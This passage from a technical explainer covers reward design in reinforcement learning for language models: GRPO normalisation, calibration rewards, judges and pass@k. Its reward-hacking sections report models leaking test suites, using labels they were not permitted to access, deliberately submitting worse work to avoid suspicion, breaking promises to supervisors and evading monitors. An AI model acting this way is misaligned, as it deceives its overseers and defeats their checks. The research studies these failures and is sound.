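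Many recipes add up several rewards, as DeepSeek did with accuracy and format. With two such rewards, each 0 or 1, one group of two responses might have totals of 0 and 1, and another might have totals of 0 and 2. The better response satisfied one criterion in the first group and both in the second. GRPO's normalisation gives both groups advantages of −1 and +1, so the extra success has no effect on the advantages.

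*GDPO* (January 2026), from NVIDIA, normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds them. The first group still gets advantages of −1 and +1, but the second gets −2 and +2. A final rescaling over the whole batch keeps the advantages in a steady range. In experiments on tool use, mathematics and programming, GDPO beat GRPO on both correctness and keeping to format or length limits. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would also give these two groups different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1.

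Normalising a sum can also cancel the weights that a developer chose. For example, with the 0.1 floor for valid format, if all five responses in a group are wrong and only one has a valid format, that response gets +2 and the others get −0.5. The values would be the same if that response had been correct.

Length penalties have the same weakness. Suppose all eight responses are correct, four are short, and the other four each lose 0.01 for length. After normalisation, the short ones get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. Reducing the penalty to 0.001 would change almost nothing. On questions the policy has mastered, even a tiny penalty becomes the whole training signal. DAPO's penalty is safer in this respect because it starts only near the length limit. A developer who normalises each reward separately can apply the weight afterwards, so a weight of 0.1 shrinks that reward's advantages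 to a tenth.

### Paying for guesses

Under a 0-or-1 reward, "I don't know" and a wrong answer both get 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right gets 0.05 on average, so even an unlikely guess has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". Sounding certain doesn't lower the reward either.

One remedy is to have the model state its confidence $c$, a number from 0 to 1, and to score that too. Let $z$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. RLCR, an earlier method, uses the reward $z-(z-c)^2$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

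$$p - p\,(1-c)^2 - (1-p)\,c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is right, and this maximum grows with accuracy. The policy therefore still has a reason to guess, but no longer has a reason to overstate its confidence. A guess that is right one time in five receives an average reward of 0.04 with a stated confidence of 20% and −0.45 with a stated confidence of 90%.

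Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, also ask the model for its confidence in its reasoning, $c_r$. For correct answers, they subtract a multiple of $(c-c_r)^2$ from the reward, so a model that is confident in its answer must also be confident in its reasoning to avoid a large penalty. For wrong answers, they subtract a multiple of $c_r^2$.

These terms make the best $c$ lower than $p$. If both multiples are 1, a policy that is right half the time does best by stating 40% confidence in its answer and 20% in its reasoning. This rewards some underconfidence, which could help on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident.

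Lee and Lee trained with GRPO on mathematics and tested on six mathematics benchmarks and six benchmarks of general reasoning and factual knowledge. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Model and training | Maths accuracy | Maths calibration error | Other accuracy | Other calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, before | 55.6 | 0.42 | 51.4 | 0.34 |
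| 0-or-1 reward | 66.6 | 0.32 | 47.2 | 0.48 |
| RLCR | 66.0 | 0.16 | 51.0 | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 66.1 | 0.15 | 51.6 | 0.17 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B, before | 33.2 | 0.63 | 46.0 | 0.44 |
| 0-or-1 reward | 59.5 | 0.35 | 40.5 | 0.53 |
| RLCR | 52.1 | 0.29 | 42.1 | 0.28 |
| RL-ARC | 56.7 | 0.25 | 43.3 | 0.19 |

Lee and Lee say that ordinary RLVR can severely damage calibration, but their results support this only outside mathematics. On mathematics, calibration error fell, probably because the models stayed almost certain of their answers while becoming more accurate. On the other benchmarks, both models became less accurate and worse calibrated. RL-ARC repaired most of the calibration damage, while the mathematics score barely dropped for Qwen3 and dropped 2.8 points for Llama.

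### Random rewards that raised scores

In June 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues published *Spurious Rewards*, which cast doubt on much of the earlier evidence about rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information and measured the gain on MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH.

| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's majority answer | 27.1 |
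| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Format only | 13.8 |

A random reward is unrelated to the response, so its advantages should average out to zero. Shao and colleagues traced the effect to clipping, which keeps the resulting updates from cancelling out. As the previous section explained, clipping limits increases in the probability of rare tokens but rarely does so for common ones, so training on random rewards tends to strengthen a policy's existing behavior. When they turned clipping off, the random reward no longer gave a reliable gain.

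Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code without running it, and its answers are more accurate when it reasons this way. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of such responses from 65% to over 90%. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models lacked this habit and mostly gained nothing from spurious rewards.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offered another explanation, that Qwen's training data had included the test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the remaining text word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On problems published after Qwen's release, its rate was zero. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, and on those only accurate rewards helped.

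Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, attributed part of the apparent gain to models learning to present answers in the expected way. Several papers had reported starting scores well below what the same models achieve with a suitable prompt. The 13.8-point gain from a format reward alone is consistent with this explanation.

The three explanations can all be true, and each would make a useless reward appear to work. So a higher MATH score for a Qwen2.5 model is weak evidence that the model learned any reasoning from the reward, unless the same experiment also includes a random reward, a test the model has not seen, or a different model family.

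### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, as with the lookup table that passes the Fibonacci tests. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports experiments in four training environments with deliberate loopholes: rules that apply only in some contexts, a flawed measure of success, a reward the model could tamper with, and a task in which the model graded its own work. Models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to.

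*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several cases of leading models doing this too. When the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed parts of the secret test suite. The model's cheating rate was the highest METR had detected in any public model in that test set-up. Anthropic found that a Claude Mythos model had gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

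Taking the reward away from hacks that a monitor catches can reinforce the hacks it misses more strongly, because group normalisation scores each response relative to the others. Suppose two of four responses fail without hacking, one hacks in a way the monitor catches, and one hacks in a way it misses. Without a monitor, each hack gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. If the monitor cuts the detected hack's reward to 0, the undetected hack's advantage rises to +1.73.

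Cloud (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, found that reward penalties during training led models to hack in ways the monitor missed. The proposed remedy, GRAFT, adds spare parameters to the model, and responses flagged by the monitor update only those. After training, the developer removes the spare parameters, which eliminates much or all of the hacking but keeps the improvement on the intended task. The monitor doesn't affect the reward, so the model has no incentive to fool the monitor. Tests covered models from 135 million to 8 billion parameters, with a related experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model.

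### Models that side with their grader

A model can hack a reward without any concept of reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a well-known game-playing agent that steered its boat in circles for reward. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on that reasoning. A model that considers hard-coding the test results, but decides against it because a grader would probably detect it, is reward-seeking without hacking. While the grader is checking its work, its behaviour looks the same as that of a model whose only goal is to do the task.

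Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader (whatever scores its outputs). They trained the model on about 9,000 invented articles, memos and transcripts written as if the belief were true. They did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve such a claim or recognise a test.

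A single belief is not enough. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may assume that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The documents therefore set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers style $f$ and users prefer the opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. If the copies use style $f$ in shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of their responses, the measure is

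$$\Delta = \log\frac{q_1}{1-q_1} - \log\frac{q_2}{1-q_2}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. As a check, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified each version's target.

They then applied it to successive checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, from a reinforcement learning run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations and three style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the model's preference for the grader over users or leadership tended to grow during training. Its preferences between the other parties changed much less.

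Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before seeing any documents, so learning that the grader rewards task completion changed little, but learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

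Hacking also seems to be correlated with reward-seeking. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack sided with the grader by a margin of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that the margin shifted far less for a hacking version of Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned hacking less thoroughly.

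The o3 checkpoints sometimes reasoned explicitly about the grader. When asked for a random odd number, a late checkpoint noticed stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers and answered 4. On evaluations designed to elicit such reasoning, the two checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts. In other cases, a model may reason about the grader without writing it out. Anthropic's monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including episodes where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

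The o3 results are the strongest evidence so far that RLVR can teach a model to care about its grader's preferences, but they come from one training run, mostly on coding tasks, and from checkpoints without safety training. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that something in the documents favoured one party over another. vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

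### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A checker never rewards a model for thinking about the checker, so why would the habit spread? Suppose an idealised update changes each response's probability in proportion to that probability and to how far its reward exceeds the average. Let $f$ be the share of responses with some trait, $R_1$ their average reward and $R_0$ the average reward of the rest. With learning rate $\eta$, the share then changes by

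$$\Delta f = \eta\, f(1-f)(R_1 - R_0)$$

This is a simple case of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If 20% of responses mention the grader, and those succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time, the share of responses that mention it grows by 0.016 times the learning rate. This happens even if mentioning the grader doesn't cause the success. A trait that no response has can't spread, however useful it would be.

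*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used GRPO to train a small artificial policy and showed that training can change how common a trait is even when the trait doesn't affect the reward. Each action's reward depended only on a hidden quality that was correlated with the trait. Under the same reward function, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

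*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a fuller framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several training pipelines and models. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards.

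Suppose each environment has a local habit that works only there, while reward-seeking works in all of them. Reward-seeking starts with a score 5 points lower than each local habit, which makes it about 150 times less likely. Each update adds 0.01 to the score of reward-seeking and 0.01 to the score of the current environment's habit. After 1,000 updates in a single environment, both have gained 10 points and the gap is unchanged. If the same updates are spread evenly over ten environments, reward-seeking still gains 10 points, but each local habit gains only 1. Reward-seeking is then 4 points ahead of each local habit, or about 55 times as likely.

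This leaves out that a rare strategy seldom appears in the samples and so grows slowly at first. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, includes the starting probability. It found that enough variety could make reward-seeking dominant even from a very low starting probability, and that lower starting probabilities required more variety.

The same argument applies to any general strategy, including careful work and checking one's own answers, so variety alone doesn't determine which one a model learns. The usual remedy for a bad habit is to train on more kinds of task until the habit no longer raises the score. This is less effective when the habit is working out what each grader rewards, because a model that does so correctly will score well on the new tasks too. Variety could also be one reason o3 and Olmo 3 gave different results, but the two models differ in many other ways, and neither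 experiment changed the variety of the training while holding the rest fixed.

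## Rewards from a judge that compares responses

Essays, advice and long explanations have no answer key, so their rewards have to come from a judge, usually another language model. As shown earlier, GRPO turns any rewards into pairwise differences, but scoring two responses separately and subtracting the scores is often less reliable than comparing the responses directly.

### Single-score and pairwise judges

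A single-score judge reads the request and one response and returns a number, such as 7 out of 10. The reward models in the first section work this way, even though they learn from pairs. A pairwise judge reads both responses together and either picks the better one or scores each.

Developers often train judges on human preference labels, which are people's verdicts on particular pairs of texts. On matters of taste, though, a judge's choices can match the labels poorly. In *Writing-Zero* (June 2025), Jia, Yang and colleagues tested two judges on two sets of labelled pairs of Chinese texts. Their single-score judge picked the preferred text 65% of the time on one set and 63% on the other, and their pairwise judge 58% and 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

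### Scores of 7.01 and 7.02

Suppose a judge gives two essays scores of 7.01 and 7.02. In a group of two, GRPO's normalisation turns any difference in scores into advantages of −1 and +1. If the judge's score for one essay varies by a tenth of a point between readings, which essay gets the +1 is close to random. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages would be only ±0.005, but their signs would be just as random.

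*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) measured this noise for a group of responses to one request. When the judge scored the same response repeatedly, its scores varied about as much as they did between responses. The problem grows during training because, as the policy improves, its responses become more uniformly good and their scores fall in a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1.

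Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Pref-GRPO* (August 2025), replace the scores with win rates. A response's win rate is the share of the other responses in its group that it beats:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[\,i \text{ beats } j\,]$$

GRPO then normalises the win rates in the usual way. Wang and colleagues tested the method only on image generation. When they trained a model with one single-score judge, its pictures became unnaturally dark while their scores kept rising. With another such judge, the colours became oversaturated and quality collapsed at around step 160. On a benchmark of how closely pictures follow their prompts, the model scored 61.3 before training, 63.6 after training with the better single-score judge and 69.5 after training with win rates from a pairwise judge.

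Wang and colleagues argue that win rates are more spread out than scores, so normalisation doesn't have to magnify small gaps. That can't be the full explanation, because normalisation gives every group the same spread in the end. In a group of two, win rates of 0 and 1 also become −1 and +1. In larger groups, win rates limit the effect of an outlier but can exaggerate the gaps between near-equal responses:

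| Score | 7.00 | 7.01 | 7.02 | 9.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage from scores | −0.59 | −0.58 | −0.57 | +1.73 |
| Advantage from win rates | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |

In a control experiment, converting the single-score judge's numbers into win rates raised the benchmark score by 0.7 points, and switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.1. The conversion alone also made the pictures much less dark.

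Wang and colleagues also flipped 10% of the verdicts at random, which lowered the score only from 69.5 to 67.9. On average, such flips turn a win rate of $w$ into $0.1 + 0.8w$, and normalisation removes both the 0.1 and the 0.8.

### From comparisons to rewards

Comparing every pair of responses in a group of $G$ takes $G(G-1)/2$ comparisons, or 28 for a group of eight and 120 for a group of sixteen. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, computing the rewards for a training step with groups of sixteen took 22 seconds, compared with 5 seconds when each response was scored separately. Each comparison takes more computation for agents, whose records of reasoning and tool use can be very long, so several methods use fewer comparisons.

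Writing-Zero picks one response in the group at random as a reference and compares the others with it, which takes 15 comparisons for a group of sixteen. A response that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1 and any other gets −1, with no normalisation. This is a coarse signal. If the reference happens to be the fourth-best response, the fifth-best gets the same −1 as the worst. But averaged over all possible references, a response with win rate $w$ gets

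$$w - (1-w) = 2w - 1$$

so the method is a cheap, noisy estimate of the all-pairs result. A very strong or very weak reference would push nearly the whole group in one direction. Jia and colleagues therefore discard a group of sixteen unless between 4 and 12 responses beat the reference.

A knockout tournament of sixteen responses also takes 15 comparisons, because each one eliminates a response until only the winner is left. Responses that survive longer rank higher, but the ranking depends heavily on the draw. In a random draw, the two best responses land in the same half 47% of the time, and the second-best is then eliminated before the final.

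ArenaRL reduces this risk by seeding the tournament. One of the sixteen responses comes from greedy decoding, and the judge first compares the other fifteen with it. The scores from these comparisons determine the seeds, and the top seed meets the bottom one. Average scores rank responses eliminated in the same round. The judge reads each agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as its final answer. Zhang and colleagues report that seeding makes the advantages nearly as accurate as those from comparing all pairs. Agents trained this way outperformed agents trained with GRPO and GSPO on travel planning, research reports and writing.

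The approach that needs the least computation is to split the group into random pairs and compare each response only with its partner (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026, *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*).

| Method | Comparisons for sixteen responses | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 120 | Share of the other fifteen beaten |
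| Seeded knockout | 30 | Round reached, then average score |
| Plain knockout | 15 | Round reached |
| One random reference | 15 | Win or loss against the reference |
| Random pairs | 8 | Win or loss against one partner |

### Cycles

A judge's verdicts may not fit any ranking. Suppose response A beats B because it is clearer, B beats C because it is more thorough, and C beats A because it is more accurate. Each response wins one of its two comparisons, so every win rate is one half. All three advantages are therefore zero, and the policy learns nothing, as it would from a unanimous group. This is reasonable because the verdicts give no reason to prefer any of the three.

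A larger group that contains a cycle can still provide a training signal. If A, B and C form a cycle but all beat a fourth response, D, they each have a win rate of 2/3 and D has a win rate of 0. GRPO then gives A, B and C an advantage of +0.58 each and D an advantage of −1.73.

When the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the methods that use fewer comparisons produce a ranking that depends on the choice of reference or the draw. With A as the reference, C gets +1 and B gets −1, but with B as the reference, A gets +1 and C gets −1. In a knockout between the three, the response that sits out the first match always wins. These effects average out over many groups only if the reference or the draw is chosen at random.

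### Comparing intervals

Lee, Noh and colleagues, in *Range-GRPO* (October 2026), estimate a reward for each response from a judge's assessment and attach a margin of error. On a small labelled set, they measure how far such estimates are from the true rewards. They then give each new response an interval intended to contain its true reward at least 90% of the time. If $c_i$ is the midpoint of the interval and $h_i$ is half its width, the advantage is

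$$A_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + h_i + h_j}\,(c_i - c_j)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how quickly uncertainty reduces the weight of a comparison. If every interval has zero width, this is the reward minus the group mean, as in Dr. GRPO.

The weights can change an advantage's sign. In one group from the training logs, a wrong response had an interval from 0 to 0.12, six correct ones had intervals from 0.71 to 1, and a seventh correct one had a wider interval, from 0.48 to 1. The seventh's midpoint of 0.738 was just below the group mean of 0.740, so midpoints alone would give it an advantage of −0.002. With $\lambda$ at 1, the formula gives +0.003, which is the right sign for a correct response. Both values are tiny compared with the advantage of about +0.09 that the other six correct responses get.

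On a synthetic task, Range-GRPO reached 39.4% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for midpoints alone. The midpoint results had a standard deviation of 14 points over three runs, so this is weak evidence for the weighting. In a larger test, Lee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 mathematics questions with answers and 1,024 questions from other subjects without answers. The model averaged 56.6% on three benchmarks outside mathematics. The best competing method with the same labels averaged 52.9%, and training with all the answers gave 57.8%. All these questions have definite answers. To use the method on essays, a developer would first need a set of essays with trusted scores.

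### Order and length

Pairwise judges often favour a response because of its position. Jia and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1,000 pairs of texts in both orders, and it scored the first text higher about 60% of the time. A judge that ignored position would do so exactly half the time, so Claude must have favoured the first text in both orders for at least a fifth of the pairs. Jia and colleagues' own judge initially favoured the second text, but reinforcement learning on balanced pairs brought its rate of choosing the first text close to 50%.

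The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair twice, swapping the order the second time, which doubles the number of judge calls. Zhang and colleagues add the scores from the two judgments. Cao and colleagues drop a pair if the two verdicts disagree. Dropping these pairs should also remove many near-ties, so fewer pairs like the essays with 7.01 and 7.02 affect the update.

Judges also tend to favour long responses. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with a single-score judge wrote 45% more than one trained with a pairwise judge. About 22% of the first model's text was needless explanation or praise of its own response, compared with 4% of the second model's.

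Cao and colleagues correct for length by multiplying each winner's reward by the length of the shortest winner in the group and dividing the result by the winner's own length. A winner twice as long as the shortest therefore has its reward halved. This could overcorrect, because some requests need a long response.

### Pairwise and single-score rewards on the same model

Experiments on text usually change other things along with the type of judge. Jia and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model in two ways and tested both versions on WritingBench, a public benchmark, and on their own set of 211 requests.

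| Training | WritingBench | Own test set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Single-score judge with GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Pairwise judge with a random reference | 8.29 | 3.84 |

The model with the highest WritingBench score in the study, 8.87, was clearly reward hacking, because its responses had degenerated into largely unreadable text.

When training started from a model that had already been through SFT, the gap on the paper's own test set was smaller, at 3.93 against 3.69. Human evaluators compared the two versions on 166 requests. They preferred the pairwise version 28 times and the single-score version 18 times, and rated the rest equal, so the difference could be due to chance. The judges were also trained on different data, about 200,000 pairs for the single-score judge and 10,000 for the pairwise one. Training with the pairwise judge produced the better model, even though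 that judge had agreed less often with the labelled preferences. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs therefore doesn't show how well a judge works when a policy is learning to exploit it.

Cao and colleagues provide a closer comparison, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained to play characters. Their full method also rewards varied responses, but they tested a version without that reward. This version scored 4.97 for speaking in character and 4.90 for knowledge of the character, compared with 4.88 and 4.79 for GRPO with single scores. General answer quality fell from 3.11 before training to 2.81 with the pairwise reward and 2.51 with single scores. The length correction and the dropped pairs may explain part of the difference between the two methods.

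Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, argue that pairwise judges introduce biases, miss fine differences in quality and give no guidance on what to fix. Their own judge writes a critique of a single response and then scores that response. Adding this score to a reward for correct answers raised an 8-billion-parameter agent from 34.0% to 36.9% on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and from 43.5% to 45.3% on web search questions. They did not test a pairwise judge, and their agent's training still relied on an answer key.

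### Checklists

A rubric, or list of criteria for a good response, makes judging easier by breaking one broad question into several narrow ones. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, May 2026) uses rubrics with learned verifiers, which are judges that answer yes or no. A language model first turns each request into a checklist. If a user asks for exactly three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel", the judge checks each requirement separately. The reward is the share of requirements met, as with the formatting rules in the previous section.

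Averaging also reduces noise if the judge's errors on different items are independent. Averaging six yes-or-no verdicts lowers the maximum standard deviation from 0.5 to about 0.2.

Dash and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The model scored 73.9% before training.

| Judge | Checklist | Whole response at once |
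|---|---|---|
| 20 billion parameters | 84.2 | 80.8 |
| 120 billion parameters | 85.0 | 85.6 |

The checklist helped only the weaker judge. When that judge assessed whole responses, it approved 48% of those that met every rule and 34% of those that didn't. When it assessed each requirement separately, it approved 87% of those that a response had met and 28% of those it had missed. Some of the judge's disagreements with the rules are reasonable, because a judge may reject a response for poor content that the rules don't cover. Training with the rule-checking program itself gave 88.9%.

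The quality of the checklist mattered too. After 200 steps with the smaller judge, the model reached 75.1% with checklists it had written itself before training, 82.4% with checklists from DeepSeek-R1 and 85.9% with the true list of constraints.

When the policy judged its own responses, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The same parameters write and judge the responses, so training can raise the reward by making the judge more lenient, until it approves almost everything. Separate judges can fail in similar ways, and may reward even an empty response if their instructions don't rule it out.

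Dash and colleagues limited the collapse by collecting several votes per item, giving the judge labelled examples, and penalising "yes" votes on responses that had failed the checklist. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps, a small gain compared with those from longer runs with a separate judge.

### Reference answers

A good example answer can also replace an answer key. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, had GPT-4o-mini write reference answers and extract their key points, with a few keywords for each. Half of the reward depends on how many of these keywords a response contains in the same order. The other half comes from small programs that check style, such as length and formatting.

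The keyword score for a key point is the length of the longest matching sequence divided by the length of the longer keyword list. If the reference's keywords are "interest", "savings" and "inflation", a response with only the first and last gets 2/3. A response that uses all three words twice gets 3/6, so simple keyword stuffing lowers the score.

Jiang and colleagues compared several rewards on Qwen2.5 base models, using GRPO and the same 10,000 requests. The table shows averages over five benchmarks of open-ended instructions.

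| Reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Random | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| Overlap of word sequences with the reference | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Judge with a rubric | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Single-score reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Keywords and style checks | 31.1 | 39.8 |

The rubric judge did no better overall than the reward model, although it did better on IFEval. Keywords and style checks gave the best results with both models, and they took very little compute to run because they needed no judge during training. But they required up to three written answers for every request, which pairwise judging does not need.

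## What improves: accuracy, range and soundness of reasoning

"Better reasoning" can mean that a model answers correctly more often on a single attempt, that it solves problems it previously couldn't solve in any realistic number of attempts, or that its written reasoning supports its answers. There is strong evidence that training improves single-attempt accuracy, but researchers still disagree about whether it widens the range of problems a model can solve. Rewarding correct answers also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

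### One attempt and many attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its questions, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. To estimate pass@k for a question, researchers usually sample $n$ responses, with $n$ at least $k$, and count the $c$ correct ones. They then calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one of those:

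$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 4 correct responses out of 256, for example, pass@64 is 69%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@64 at the same time. This could happen on a two-question test if training makes the model much better at one question and slightly worse at the other.

| | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@64 before | Pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 30% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
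| Question B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 47% |
| Average | 17.5% | 45.5% | 98% | 74% |

On Question B, a drop of four points in single attempts halves the chance of succeeding at least once in 64.

A high pass@64, like MaxRL's savings in samples, is directly useful only when a checker can pick out the correct response. It also matters for further training, because GRPO can reinforce a correct response only if the policy samples it.

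### Accuracy without rationales

R1-Zero is the clearest evidence that a model can become much more accurate without human-written rationales. DeepSeek trained it by applying GRPO to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, with no SFT beforehand. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, explain that they left out SFT because human ways of reasoning might limit what the model tried. They prompted the model to reason before answering but didn't specify how to reason.

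Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses each, so the full run of 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million responses. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.001, a fortieth of the value in DeepSeek's first GRPO experiments. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, which let the policy move far from its starting point.

Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average score of human competitors. Taking the most common answer from several responses raised it to 86.7%. The responses became steadily longer, and the model more often checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in the passages where it did this.

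Accuracy and response length jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The old limit had probably been reducing accuracy.

The experiments with spurious rewards showed that a higher score doesn't always mean better reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that most of the gain from short training runs came from better formatting, and that longer training also improved reasoning modestly. Better formatting may explain some of R1-Zero's early progress too, but it is unlikely to explain all of the model's 62-point gain on competition problems.

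R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response. The training also did little to improve performance on tasks the rewards didn't cover. The table compares R1-Zero with the final R1, whose training added supervised fine-tuning and preference rewards.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Chinese high school maths olympiad | 88.1 | 78.8 |
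| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

The extra stages made R1 far better than R1-Zero at following instructions and answering general requests. They added little to its AIME score, and R1-Zero scored higher on the other two reasoning tests.

### Do trained models solve new problems?

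R1-Zero's gain on AIME is in pass@1, so it doesn't show whether training let the model solve problems it couldn't solve before, even with many attempts. DeepSeek's first GRPO experiments had improved majority-vote accuracy but not pass@k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) tested whether this pattern was general.

The study compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Most of the mathematics models were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. Both versions of each model received the same prompt, without worked examples.

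The trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had a single attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Two stronger trained models, one trained with DAPO, led their base models by nearly 30 points at one attempt but also fell behind eventually as attempts increased. During training, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

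Lucky guesses could explain some of this. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model gave at least one soundly reasoned response to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model did so for 5 of 6 problems, excluding one ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The base models were not just guessing, though the AIME sample is tiny.

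Yue and colleagues also found that the base model already assigned reasonable probability to the reasoning in the trained model's responses. They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports a similar result for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model. After training, the model solved 29 GSM8K problems that the base model had got wrong with greedy decoding, but the base model also solved all 29 within 64 samples. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because GSM8K is easy and the base model answered these problems correctly in 23.5% of its attempts, which made at least one success in 64 samples almost certain.

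### Longer training and harder tasks

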